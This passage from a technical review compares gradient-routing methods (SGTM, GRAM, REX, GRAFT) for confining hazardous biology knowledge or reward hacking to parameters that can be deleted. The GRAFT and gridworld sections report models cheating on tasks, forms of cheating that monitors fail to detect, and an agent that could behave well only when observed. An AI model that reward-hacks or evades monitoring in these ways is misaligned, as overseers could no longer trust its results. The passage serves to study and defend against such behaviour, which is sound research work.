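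Raising core robustness across its full range also lowered the compute ratio on topics whose modules stayed on from 1.05 to 0.92, because the modules became less specialised. The ratio on ablated topics fell from 0.77 to 0.71, so removal improved slightly. Roland and colleagues recommend setting core robustness between 0.2 and 0.5. A developer who only wants the ablated model might prefer 0, which gave the best general performance after ablation but slightly weaker removal.

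That option requires good labels, because unlabelled batches activate every module. In the experiment with half the labels missing, the modules were therefore active on at least half of the training text, yet the ablated model did nearly as well on general text as a model trained on filtered data. This may be partly because roughly 40% of batches trained the core alone, and the unusually small size of the modules may also have helped.

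Ward and colleagues use a similar remedy, which they call anchor updates, in reinforcement learning. They add two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. For an anchor update, they switch off the deletable adapter, let the model attempt some tasks and train only the adapter they will keep.

Leaving out these updates had mixed effects. Across six small test environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two and below that of the original model in another. Lost learning alone cannot explain a fall below the original model, because the original parameters were frozen and a model that lost everything it had learned would return to its original performance. The remaining adapter must have made the model worse when used without the omitted updates.

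On the arithmetic task with the 8-billion-parameter model, however, anchor updates made no significant difference. The model solved 79.2% of problems with them and 77.8% without them, up from 60.2% before this training. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchor updates would become essential in longer training runs.

### Adding modules without activating more at once

When Roland and colleagues increased the number of GRAM modules from four to 20, the compute ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88. Deleting the modules did no more harm to general performance with 20 than with four, even though total deletable capacity was about five times as large, assuming each module kept the width used in their main story experiment.

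This is evidence against using the deletable share of the stored model to predict over-absorption. The active share stayed constant because at most one module was on at a time. With core robustness at 0.5, each module was active on 12.5% of general batches with four modules and 2.5% with 20. The core never trained alongside a larger deletable part, so it had no more opportunity to depend on one.

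The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if a single module became five times as large. The ratio of 0.88 was lower than the 0.94 in the main experiment with four modules, probably because the training data differed. General stories made up 80% of the training tokens in the module-count experiment, compared with about 92% in the main one if all topics were equally common.

### Splitting a network in half

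An even split would expose far more of a network's general ability to deletion. Cloud and colleagues tested such a split on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a code, in this case 32 numbers, and then reconstructs the image from it. Masks let the digits 0 to 4 train the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16.

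To find out what the bottom half contained, the researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from it alone. Lower errors in the table mean better reconstructions. The penalty, a form of regularisation, discourages large values in the code and correlations between its two halves.

| Training | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |
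| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalty only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Only the combination of routing and the penalty produced a clean split. The network in the last row, which had never trained on the digits 0 to 4, could still encode them as well as the others, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. This helps explain the result, since without some pressure to discard unnecessary information, training on one group of digits also produces features that work for the other.

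The important part of the penalty was the L1 term, which penalises large values. Without the correlation term, the halves still separated, with errors of 0.28 and 0.11. Cloud and colleagues consider this separation unnatural for digits and say it required heavy regularisation. They also divided the code into ten parts, one for each digit, so the method does not depend on having two equal halves.

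They then applied the half-and-half design to CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They assigned half the channels in an image classifier's final encoding to the first 50 classes and the other half to the last 50. The two halves specialised strongly, but the classifier became significantly less accurate. Brief checks suggested that routing caused the loss of accuracy and that the L1 penalty only sharpened the separation.

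One possible reason is that each class could train the encoder through only half of the channels. But the researchers report no unequal splits for this classifier, so they cannot say whether a different split would have hurt performance less. Both tasks also gave each half of the network half of the classes to learn, whereas the subjects that developers want to remove are usually rare.

Ward and colleagues used an equal split in a more practical setting. Their two adapters are the same size, so ablation deletes half of the trained parameters. On the arithmetic task, the ablated model still did about as well as the best competing methods. In the coding experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model, they also trained both adapters without routing and then deleted one. Under ordinary prompts, this model solved more tasks than the routed one, so deleting half of the trained parameters does not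 by itself explain the routed model's lower score. This evidence is thin because they trained each model only once and tested it on 99 tasks.

Equal sizes also simplify their training rule. When a flagged attempt updates only the deletable adapter, they double its gradient to make up for the blocked update to the other adapter. In doing so, they assume that the adapters have the same number of parameters, and they leave unequal sizes to future work.

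## Keeping training stable

People call training "unstable" when they mean any of four quite different problems:

- **Divergence:** the loss climbs and doesn't come back down, which usually ruins the run.
- **Variation between seeds:** the same settings succeed in some runs and fail in others. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.
- **Fading specialisation:** the loss looks healthy, but modules that had begun to divide the work become alike again.
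- **Slow learning:** the model improves steadily but needs more computation to reach a given loss.

Cloud et al., Shilov et al., Roland et al. and Ward et al. report no run that diverged because of the size of its deletable part. Showing such an effect would require training the same model with the same data and masks, using several seeds for each size, and finding that the loss diverges at some sizes but not others. Almost any network diverges if the learning rate is high enough, so a more sensitive test would check whether the highest stable learning rate changes with size. The four groups' experiments do show that masks, optimizers and the grouping of data can disturb training while the size stays the same.

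### Masking activations or parameters

The original form of gradient routing masks activations, while SGTM masks parameter gradients. Both stop forget data from changing a retained unit's incoming weights, but activation masking also distorts the gradients of the parameters that are supposed to learn.

Suppose that a deletable unit in an early layer has output $a$, and that raising $a$ by 1 directly raises the score $s$ of the word "forest" by 1. The same output also feeds a retained unit in a later layer, which lowers the score by 2. The true derivative is

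$$\frac{ds}{da} = 1 - 2 = -1$$

so the network should lower $a$ to predict "forest" better. An activation mask on the retained unit hides the second path. The computed derivative is then +1, the optimizer raises $a$, and the prediction gets worse. Under parameter masking, the deletable unit gets the true derivative, so a small enough step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss on that example. The sign will not flip for most units, but the gradient can be wrong in size wherever a path through a masked unit is missing.

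Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia, with 64 deletable units and one deletable head per layer in both. The model with activation masks finished with roughly the same losses, on biology and on other subjects, as the weakly filtered model had after 20% of its training. It followed much the same course as the weakly filtered model but learned more slowly. The deletable part was the same size in both methods, so its size cannot explain the difference.

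Besides using a different kind of mask, the older method leaves some layers unmasked and lets forget data update the outgoing weights of retained units. The outgoing weights are an unlikely cause, because a model trained with parameter masks that let forget data update those weights finished with a lower loss on retained subjects than standard SGTM did. That leaves the blocked gradients as the most plausible cause, as Shilov and colleagues argue, although they report no run that changed only the gradient blocking.

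They also tried switching off the retained units while the network predicted forget data. This changes the prediction as well as the gradients. It also slowed learning, though less than the activation-gradient masks did.

### Negative mask weights

Expand, Route, Ablate does more than block gradients, since its strongest mask weight, the −0.75 for "tree", reverses them. Cloud and colleagues set the weight for each word by blending this value with an ordinary weight of 1:

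$$\alpha = w \times 1 + (1 - w) \times (-0.75)$$

Here $w$ is 0 for words that occur only in forget stories and close to 1 for words that are no more common there than elsewhere. The result is negative only when $w$ is below about 0.43. Of the 20 common words with listed values, only "tree" falls below that threshold.

The paper doesn't explain why the weight is negative rather than zero. Forget stories still update the outgoing weights and the last three layers, which have no masks. One plausible reason for the negative weight is that it reverses the gradient, which may offset some of what those parts learn about trees.

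In the earlier toy model, a negative weight can cause real divergence. With $n_F$ new neurons, $n_R$ original ones and a remaining error $e$, the changes at each "tree" are

$$\Delta F = \eta \, n_F \, e \qquad\qquad \Delta R = -0.75 \, \eta \, n_R \, e$$

The error shrinks only if $n_F$ is greater than $0.75\,n_R$, so the new neurons must make up more than 43% of the layer. With 64 new neurons beside 2,048 original ones, the effect of the original neurons outweighs that of the new ones, and the prediction gets worse at every step.

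The real model evidently trained, and it may have avoided divergence for several reasons. The gradient on a word's score cannot exceed 1 in size, whereas the error in the toy model grows without limit. The unmasked parts of the network also keep learning to predict "tree", and most words have a positive $\alpha$. Still, if too small a deletable part can make training diverge, it would be sensible to look for this where mask weights are strongly negative.

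Cloud and colleagues also worried that the "tug of war" between old and new neurons might explain the high loss on forget stories after ablation. In that case, the method would have suppressed certain words without confining any knowledge to the new neurons. The ablated model should then be especially bad at the routed words, because the new neurons would no longer be there to raise those words' scores. In preliminary measurements, however, the routed models had a lower average loss on routed words than a model trained only on retain stories, and a higher average loss on the other words in forget stories.

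### What Adam does to a masked gradient

Masks change gradients, but the optimizer decides how far each parameter moves. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2 \qquad \text{step} = -\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

(This omits a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.) A parameter can therefore keep moving when its gradient is zero. Suppose a weight has had a gradient of 1 for a long time, so $m$ and $v$ are both 1, and a mask then sets its gradient to 0. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the values used for GRAM, $m$ falls to 0.9 and $v$ to 0.95. The weight still takes 92% of a normal step ($0.9/\sqrt{0.95}$). This movement contains no information from the masked batch, so it isn't leakage, but a rarely used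 module would keep drifting on old gradients after each of its own batches.

Following SGTM, Roland and colleagues give the core and each module a separate optimizer, which takes a step only when its module receives a gradient. Adam already tracks every parameter separately, so the benefit of separate optimizers comes from skipping steps. They use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so skipping steps also keeps an idle module's weights from shrinking.

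Separate optimizers don't solve a second problem, which is that Adam cancels uniform changes in gradient scale. If every gradient in a module doubles, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both double and the step stays the same. GRAFT, the reinforcement learning method of Ward and colleagues, multiplies the gradient by 0 for the kept adapter and by 2 for the deletable one when the monitor flags an attempt, but Adam would partly undo the doubling.

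Suppose every gradient is 1 before routing in each of two training steps. The monitor flags no attempts in the first step and all of them in the second. To keep the arithmetic short, $m$ is the current gradient and $v$ is the plain average of the squared gradients so far. The table gives the size of each movement in units of the learning rate.

| Step | Kept adapter | Deletable adapter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
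| First step, either optimizer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second step, ordinary Adam | 0 | $2/\sqrt{2.5} = 1.26$ | 1.26 |
| Second step, GRAFT's optimizer | 0 | $2/\sqrt{1} = 2$ | 2 |

Under ordinary Adam, the flagged attempts move the model only 63% as far as the unflagged ones. The model would therefore learn flagged behaviour more slowly, much as if the monitor had reduced the reward for it, and GRAFT is meant to keep the monitor from affecting the reward. To avoid this, Ward and colleagues calculate $v$ from the unrouted gradients, replacing the factors of 0 and 2 with 1. In the example, $v$ then stays at 1, which preserves the doubling.

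The factor of 2 is right only for adapters of equal size. If the deletable adapter had 1/32 of the trainable parameters, the same reasoning would give a factor of 32, and GRAFT's optimizer would not reduce it. The adapter's few parameters would then take very large steps whenever the monitor flagged an attempt, which could well make training diverge. SGTM has no such factor, so a small deletable part is more likely to learn slowly than to diverge.

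### Grouping batches, and the anomaly at 5 billion parameters

Large models train on batches too big to process at once. The training code splits each batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Roland and colleagues did this in two ways. In uniform accumulation, every micro-batch in an update has the same label and the same masks. In heterogeneous accumulation, one update mixes several kinds of data, and for each micro-batch the code freezes the modules that shouldn't learn from it, though they still contribute to the prediction.

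In their scaling study, the researchers used uniform accumulation for GRAM up to 2 billion parameters. This made the modules worse at their own subjects, so they oversampled those subjects by a factor of three or four to compensate. At 5 billion parameters they switched to heterogeneous accumulation but left the oversampling unchanged. With its virology module switched on, this largest model did better on virology than the trend in smaller models had suggested. The researchers call the result anomalous and mark their guess at the correct value with a dotted line on their chart.

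The anomaly is therefore none of the four problems above, since the model learned virology better than expected. Their explanation is plausible but rests on single runs. They trained only one 5-billion-parameter GRAM model, and checked the effect of accumulation at 200 million parameters with one seed and no oversampling:

| Text | Ordinary model, uniform | Ordinary model, heterogeneous | GRAM, uniform | GRAM, heterogeneous |
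|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Subjects with their module on | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Subjects with their module off | – | – | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The figures are compute ratios. The ordinary model has no modules, so its figures in the second row are its results on the four special subjects. Heterogeneous accumulation greatly improved what GRAM's modules learned but barely changed removal.

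Roland and colleagues suggest that uniform accumulation dilutes each module's updates with gradients from general text. That can't be the full explanation, because the ordinary model also did much worse with uniform accumulation. Uniform accumulation may slow the learning of rare subjects in any model because their text arrives in bursts. At 200 million parameters, each subject would have had only about 45 of some 18,000 updates to itself.

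Larger modules are a poor explanation for the 5-billion-parameter result. Each module made up a bigger share of that model than of any smaller one, but that share had been rising gradually, while the change in accumulation was abrupt.

### Two equal experts in a gridworld

The best evidence of fading specialisation comes from the agent that Cloud and colleagues trained to seek a diamond rather than a ghost. The two targets sit on random squares of a five-by-five grid, and the agent has up to 32 moves to reach one. At the start of each episode, each target is randomly set as observed or unobserved, and the researchers can identify a target the agent reaches only if it is observed. The agent can see which targets are observed, so it could learn to behave well only when someone is watching.

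The agent's two experts, $E_D$ for the diamond and $E_G$ for the ghost, have identical shapes. The gating network sets the weight $\Gamma$, between 0 and 1, in their blend:

$$\text{output} = \Gamma E_D + (1 - \Gamma) E_G$$

During training, the agent earns the same reward for reaching either target. Afterwards, the researchers fix $\Gamma$ at 1, which removes the ghost expert and therefore half of the expert parameters.

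Even when only 1% of targets were observed, the remaining agent did better than the two practical alternatives. One alternative penalised the agent for reaching observed ghosts, and the agent learned to avoid those but walk to unobserved ghosts when they were nearer than the diamond. The other discarded every episode in which the agent reached an unobserved target, and its agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond when less than 40% of targets were observed.

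At 10%, the researchers also compared routing with an idealised filter that could identify every target but used only a tenth of the episodes. The agent trained with the filter needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but its average return eventually became about 0.2 higher, where reaching the diamond is worth 1 and the ghost −1. The routed agent almost never set out for the ghost, but it would walk onto a ghost on its shortest path to the diamond.

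Cloud and colleagues then tested routing and the learned gate separately. With routing but a gate fixed at 0.5, the experts began to specialise early in training, but on average the difference between them faded. With a learned gate but no routing, the experts did not specialise reliably, which looks more like variation between seeds than fading specialisation. Performance was stable only with both routing and a learned gate.

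The fading is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialisation always reinforces itself once labelled data has started it. With the gate fixed at 0.5, both experts had equal weight in every unlabelled episode, and nothing in the reward kept them different. A learned gate can reinforce specialisation because each expert's gradient is proportional to its weight in the blend. If the gate gives more weight to the ghost expert on the way to a ghost, that expert also does most of the learning. The researchers suggest that routing in turn helps by reducing the noise from the gate early in training, when it still weights the experts poorly.

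The two experts were always the same size, so the experiment can't show whether an unequal split would fade faster. But results can be consistent between seeds with an equal split. In the autoencoder that divided its code evenly between two groups of digits, the error on the digits that one half was meant to exclude stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 in the middle 90% of runs. Ward and colleagues saw far larger differences between runs on their arithmetic task, where two of three runs collapsed, but those runs used no routing.

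### Router instability and the z-loss

Adding a learned gate also brings in the problems of mixture-of-experts routers, such as expert collapse and router scores that grow very large. Large scores make the router's choices sensitive to rounding error. Many models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart just above 1 but 0.5 apart near 100. Rounding alone can therefore shift a score near 100 by up to 0.25, which is enough to change the odds between two experts by 28%.

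The usual remedy is the router z-loss, which Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces to a model called ST-MoE. For a token with router scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the penalty is

$$L_z = \Big( \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j} \Big)^2$$

averaged over tokens. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give a penalty of about 3. Adding 100 to each score leaves the probabilities exactly as they were but raises the penalty to about 10,350. As Li stresses, the z-loss controls the scale of the scores and is a different mechanism from the balancing loss.

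SGTM and GRAM have no router, so the z-loss does not apply to them. The gridworld agent does have a gate, and an extra loss trains it to put nearly all its weight on the expert that matches a labelled target. The gate can only get closer to this by making its scores more extreme, whereas the z-loss keeps scores small. Cloud and colleagues scaled this extra loss by only 0.01, and the gate worked well in their tiny network, but the same design in a large language model might need something like a z-loss to limit the scores.

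## Adding deletable parameters to a trained model

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, so gradient routing could control from the first batch where they learned the unwanted capability. Developers who already have a large model may not want to train another one just to make virology removable. They could add deletable parameters to the existing model instead, but its retained parameters may already hold the capability.

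The toy model shows why extra capacity alone would not help. Its retained and deletable units made contributions $R$ and $F$, which both started at 0 and had to add up to 1. In a trained model, the retained units already predict well, so $R$ is close to 1 and the remaining error, $1 - R - F$, is close to 0. The new deletable units therefore learn almost nothing from forget data, whether there are 64 of them or 64,000. This is the reverse of absorption, in which the deletable units leave the retained units little to learn.

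Another option is to find the parameters that hold the capability and delete them. Cloud and colleagues are pessimistic about this because researchers have had only modest success in identifying the sub-network behind a task after training, and because models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly.

A method for trained models therefore has to either move existing knowledge out of the retained parameters, as REX does, or capture only what the model learns after the deletable parameters are added, as GRAFT does. Both methods appeared in October 2026.

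### Copying and weakening experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes REX ("relocating into removable experts"), which researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory designed for mixture-of-experts models. They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which have 40 layers of 256 experts, and on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 30 layers of 128. In all three models, the router picks eight experts per token, and each layer also has an MLP that processes every token. The forget data was text on hazardous biology or on cybersecurity, and the retain data was educational web text.

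The procedure has five steps:

1. **Copy.** For each expert, count how often the router picks it on forget data and on retain data, and subtract the second frequency from the first. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router weights. The copies are the deletable experts.
2. **Weaken.** Multiply each copied expert's original by a fixed factor, which was 0.5 for Qwen3.5 on biology.
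3. **Relocate.** Train the experts and routers on both kinds of data, with masks and two extra losses that steer the router. Everything else stays frozen.
4. **Delete.** Remove the deletable experts and their router weights.
5. **Clean up.** Apply a short round of conventional unlearning to what remains.

The subtraction in the first step keeps general-purpose experts from being copied. Suppose the router picks one expert for 31% of biology tokens and 30% of general tokens, and another for 9% of biology tokens and 2% of general tokens. The first expert processes more biology tokens, but its difference is only 1 percentage point, compared with 7 for the second. A copy of the first would contain little that is specific to biology.

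Weakening the originals is a compromise. According to the researchers, originals at full strength would compete with their copies for biology tokens and make relocation much harder, while setting them to zero would badly damage general ability. In the toy model, weakening the originals lowers $R$, which gives the deletable units something to contribute.

During relocation, forget data can update only the deletable experts and the routers, and retain data can update only the original experts and the routers. The training code also disables the deletable experts on retain data, so the original experts have to handle general text without them. The researchers expect the original experts to gradually forget biology because they receive no training on it, and call this directed forgetting. It resembles the overwriting of shared neurons in *Memorization Sinks*.

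### An uneven load on purpose

The masks determine which experts learn, but after training the router has to choose between old and new experts without being told what kind of text it is reading. REX therefore trains it with two further losses. Let $\bar{z}$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the deletable experts, before the mask on retain data applies. The first loss, called the mass loss, sets a floor on this share for forget data and a ceiling for retain data:

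$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_f \max(0,\ \tau_f - \bar{z}) & \text{on forget data} \\ \lambda_r \max(0,\ \bar{z} - \tau_r) & \text{on retain data} \end{cases}$$

For Qwen3.5, the floor $\tau_f$ was 0.75 and the ceiling $\tau_r$ was 0.02, with weights $\lambda_f = 6$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. If the deletable experts receive 60% of the weight on a batch of biology text, the loss is $6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$. Once they receive 75%, the loss is zero and no longer affects the router.

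A low total weight doesn't guarantee that the router leaves the deletable experts out. One of them could still be among the eight that run on a general token, with a tiny weight. The second loss, called the rank loss, prevents this by acting on the order of the router's scores:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big)$$

averaged over retain tokens. Here $s_K$ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, which is the score a deletable expert must beat to be picked, and $h_{\max}$ is the highest score among the deletable experts. The margin $\delta$ was 0.1. If $s_K$ is 2.00 and $h_{\max}$ is 1.95, the gap is 0.05 too small, and the loss is 0.05 before its weight of 30.

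These targets are the opposite of what a load-balancing loss encourages. Under an even load, the eight deletable experts, out of 264 in total, would get 3% of the routing weight. Biology made up 60% of the relocation data for Qwen3.5, so a router that exactly met both targets would give the deletable experts about 46%, or 15 times as much.

On ordinary text, where biology is rare, the same router would give the deletable experts only slightly more than 2%, so their load would look roughly even although they were highly specialised. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026), a study of other ways to train routers, makes the same distinction in its full title, which includes the phrase "Balanced Usage Is Not Expert Specialization".

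The routers did not fully meet the targets. On biology text, the deletable experts' share rose from 17–27% before relocation to 65–76% after it. On cybersecurity text, it reached only 35–47%, perhaps because there was much less forget data and relocation was therefore shorter. On general text, the highest share was 20%, ten times the ceiling, in Intern-S2 after the biology run. Yet deleting those experts lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by only about one point.

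### What deletion removed and what cleanup removed

For the main result, the researchers tested Qwen3.5's hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The finished model scored 80.8% with the deletable experts and 32.4% without them, a fall of 48.4 points. Deleting the experts also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.9 points. That left it 5.2 points below the original model, because relocation and cleanup had already reduced the full version's general ability.

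The fall of 48.4 points combines the effects of deletion and cleanup. The table gives scores on the biology questions at each stage.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After relocation, nothing deleted | 81.8 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| After deletion | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| After deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Deletable experts put back after cleanup | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
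| Original after cleanup alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |

Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5's score by 18.9 points, a third of its margin above chance. It lowered Gemma 4's score by 6.0 points, or 12% of its margin. The cleanup then lowered the three models' scores by another 30.5 to 36.6 points, so most of the knowledge the test could detect was still in the retained parameters after deletion.

The cleanup uses RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an existing unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representation of biology text towards a random direction while holding its representation of general text in place. The same cleanup got the original Qwen3.5, which has no deletable experts, down to 41.6%. Relocation and deletion improved on this by 9.2 points for Qwen3.5, and by 3.7 to 14.9 points across the three models.

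Putting the deletable experts back restored Qwen3.5's score to 80.8%. The researchers conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts, but that seems too strong. The cleanup changed only the MLPs in three early layers, and before it the model scored 62.9% without any deletable experts. Much of the knowledge was probably still in later layers, and putting the experts back may have worked partly by letting biology tokens bypass the altered MLPs. Intern-S2 recovered only to 61.9%, well below its 79.4% before the cleanup, which would be surprising if the deletable experts held everything the model needed.

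Deletion and cleanup also lowered Qwen3.5's score on the neighbouring biology and health subjects in MMLU from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Cleanup alone did much less harm. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects after cleanup alone and 68.2% after the full procedure. The deletable experts, or the training that went with them, evidently affected knowledge of general biology as well as hazardous biology.

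### Fine-tuning the model afterwards

Deletion looks more valuable when the model goes through further training. The researchers fine-tuned several versions on the same 250 million tokens of instructions, from which they had removed the life-science data. The biology scores afterwards were:

| Treatment before fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup alone | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
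| Deletion and cleanup | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Cleanup, with the experts deleted only after fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Fine-tuning undid most of the effect of cleanup alone. It also undid the cleanup in the second row, where Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores after deletion without cleanup, 62.9% and 64.3%. In these two models, fine-tuning reversed the removal that came from adjusting the remaining parameters but not the removal that came from deletion.

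The third row is REX's recommended procedure, in which the developer puts the deletable experts back, fine-tunes the whole model, and then deletes those experts. The researchers argue that the router sends any biology-related tokens to the deletable experts, which then receive most of the resulting updates. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves that experts learn only from the tokens they process. However, every token also updates the attention layers.

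Only the developer can use this protection. Someone who downloads the public model has no deletable experts to put back, so their fine-tuning is closer to the case in the second row, where Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%.

### Which parts of REX made the difference?

The researchers retrained Intern-S2 on biology without some of REX's components and measured each version before cleanup. The copying and weakening steps stayed the same.

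| Components used in relocation | Score before deletion | Score after deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| Deletable experts available on retain data | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Gradient masks only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

The last row uses only the masking idea from SGTM. The complete method has the best score after deletion, and the routing losses contribute most to that result. But deletion changed the score by about the same amount in every row, and by slightly more with gradient masks only. The other components lowered the final score mainly by making the whole model worse at biology before deletion. That may still be useful to a developer, but it is weak evidence that those components moved more knowledge into the deletable experts. Each version was run only once, so a difference of one or two points may be chance.

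The learning rates are another reason to doubt that the deletable experts learned much that was new. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the researchers set the deletable experts' learning rate to zero during relocation, so those experts remained slightly noisy copies of the originals. Relocation instead changed the strength of the originals, their training on general text, and the router. Capacity therefore matters differently here than in SGTM or GRAM. The deletable part needs enough experts to include the ones the subject already depends on, rather than enough parameters to learn the subject from scratch.

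### Eight experts in every layer

REX added eight deletable experts per layer in every experiment. The router also picks eight experts for each token, so the deletable experts can process a biology token without the original ones. With only four deletable experts, at least half of the experts processing each token would be original. The router could still give the four deletable experts most of the weight, but a minimum share of 75% would be harder to reach. This may be a good reason to add at least as many experts as the router picks, although the researchers do not give a reason.

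In Qwen3.5, eight deletable experts make up 3% of the enlarged layer. If nearly all of the model's 35 billion parameters are in its experts, the deletable ones have about 1 billion parameters. They add almost no computation per token, because the router still picks eight experts in total.

In Gemma 4, whose layers have half as many experts, the deletable share is 5.9%, about twice as large. But deletion removed the least knowledge from Gemma 4 on both subjects. The larger share is unlikely to have caused this. The researchers weakened Gemma 4's originals less, multiplying them by 0.7, and gave it about half as much general text during the biology relocation. Gemma 4 also has a large MLP that processes every token, which relocation leaves unchanged. The comparison shows that the share of experts is a poor guide to how much knowledge deletion will remove.

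A control experiment with size held constant also showed that which experts were deleted mattered far more than how many. The researchers took the relocated Intern-S2 model and deleted eight randomly chosen original experts per layer instead of the deletable ones. Over five random choices, the average biology score was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before deletion. Deleting the eight deletable experts lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was about the same in both cases.

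### Two small adapters on a frozen model

GRAFT avoids most of REX's difficulties because it doesn't try to remove what the model already knows. Ward and colleagues freeze the trained model and train only the two adapters, then delete one of them. Attempts that the monitor flags for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) update only the deletable adapter, while all other attempts update both.

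Each adapter is a small MLP beside the existing one in every transformer block. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect at first. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 hidden units per layer. A unit has three sets of 4,096 weights, and there are 36 layers, so one adapter has

$$3 \times 4{,}096 \times 64 \times 36 = 28.3 \text{ million}$$

parameters. The table compares the three models that Ward and colleagues trained.

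| Model | Units per layer in each adapter | Parameters in each adapter | Share of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 16 | 0.83M | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 28.3M | 0.35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 62.9M | 0.2% |

The deletable share of parameters falls as the models grow, but the tasks and training methods also change. Ward and colleagues say they did not systematically study adapter size or try to optimise it.

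They compared LoRA adapters, which adjust existing weight matrices, with small MLPs, and found that LoRA confined the unwanted behaviour to the deletable adapter less well. They think this is because two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add together. If both could represent any change to the matrix, every unflagged attempt would give them identical gradients, and they would change in the same way. Two small MLPs have separate hidden units, so they can learn different things. Roland and colleagues found little difference between LoRA and MLP modules in GRAM, but there the retained part was the main network rather than a second adapter of the same kind.

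GRAFT also changes how the model learns from rewards. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. Suppose two flagged attempts both earn 1, and two unflagged attempts earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts score +0.25 and −0.75. The retained adapter learns only from these two, and because their scores sum to −0.5, they would on balance teach it to do less of everything. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, which makes the average 0.5 and the scores +0.5 and −0.5. Ward and colleagues found that without this change, the model performed less stably after they deleted an adapter.

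### The same adapters without routing

Before training with GRAFT, Qwen3-8B cheated on 4.7% of attempts at the arithmetic task. After the training, with one adapter deleted, it cheated on 1.6%. Ward and colleagues also trained the same two adapters without routing, so every attempt updated both, and again deleted one. That model cheated on roughly 22% of attempts, although it was just as good at the arithmetic.

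This is the clearest evidence that adding deletable parameters is not enough to make the cheating removable. Both versions had 28.3 million deletable parameters in the same places, and these were deleted before the test. Without routing, nothing caused the two adapters to learn different things, so deleting one left much of the cheating in the other.

The comparison is less informative about how well a deletable adapter works when labels are missing. In this task the monitor caught every instance of the most common form of cheating, and the forms it could not detect never became common during training, so the retained adapter had little unlabelled cheating to learn from. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. A model that already earns the reward by cheating in one way has less to gain from finding another.

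Preempting exploration needs very little capacity, since the deletable adapter only has to learn one easy trick. But preemption can't explain every result. In some of the six small environments, the model kept cheating in undetectable ways throughout training but rarely did so after the adapter was deleted. In those environments, the adapter must have helped in another way, by reducing the error on undetected cheating or by taking a larger share of each update.

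Whether this works depends on how similar the detected and undetected forms of the unwanted behaviour are. In one small environment, the model could earn extra reward by adding unnecessary words to its answers, and the monitor detected only some of those words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable words with the undetectable ones, the final model's rate of unwanted behaviour rose from about zero to about 60%. The adapters had the same number of parameters in both cases.

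The deletable adapter sometimes learned something broader than the cheating the monitor had flagged. In a different programming environment with a similar format, the 8-billion-parameter model cheated on 39.6% of attempts with both adapters on, mostly in a way that was impossible in the arithmetic task. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the model's rate of 11.5% before training. But in most variants with a less similar format, the adapter had little effect on cheating, so what it had learned was still partly tied to the format.

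### Training the deletable adapter first

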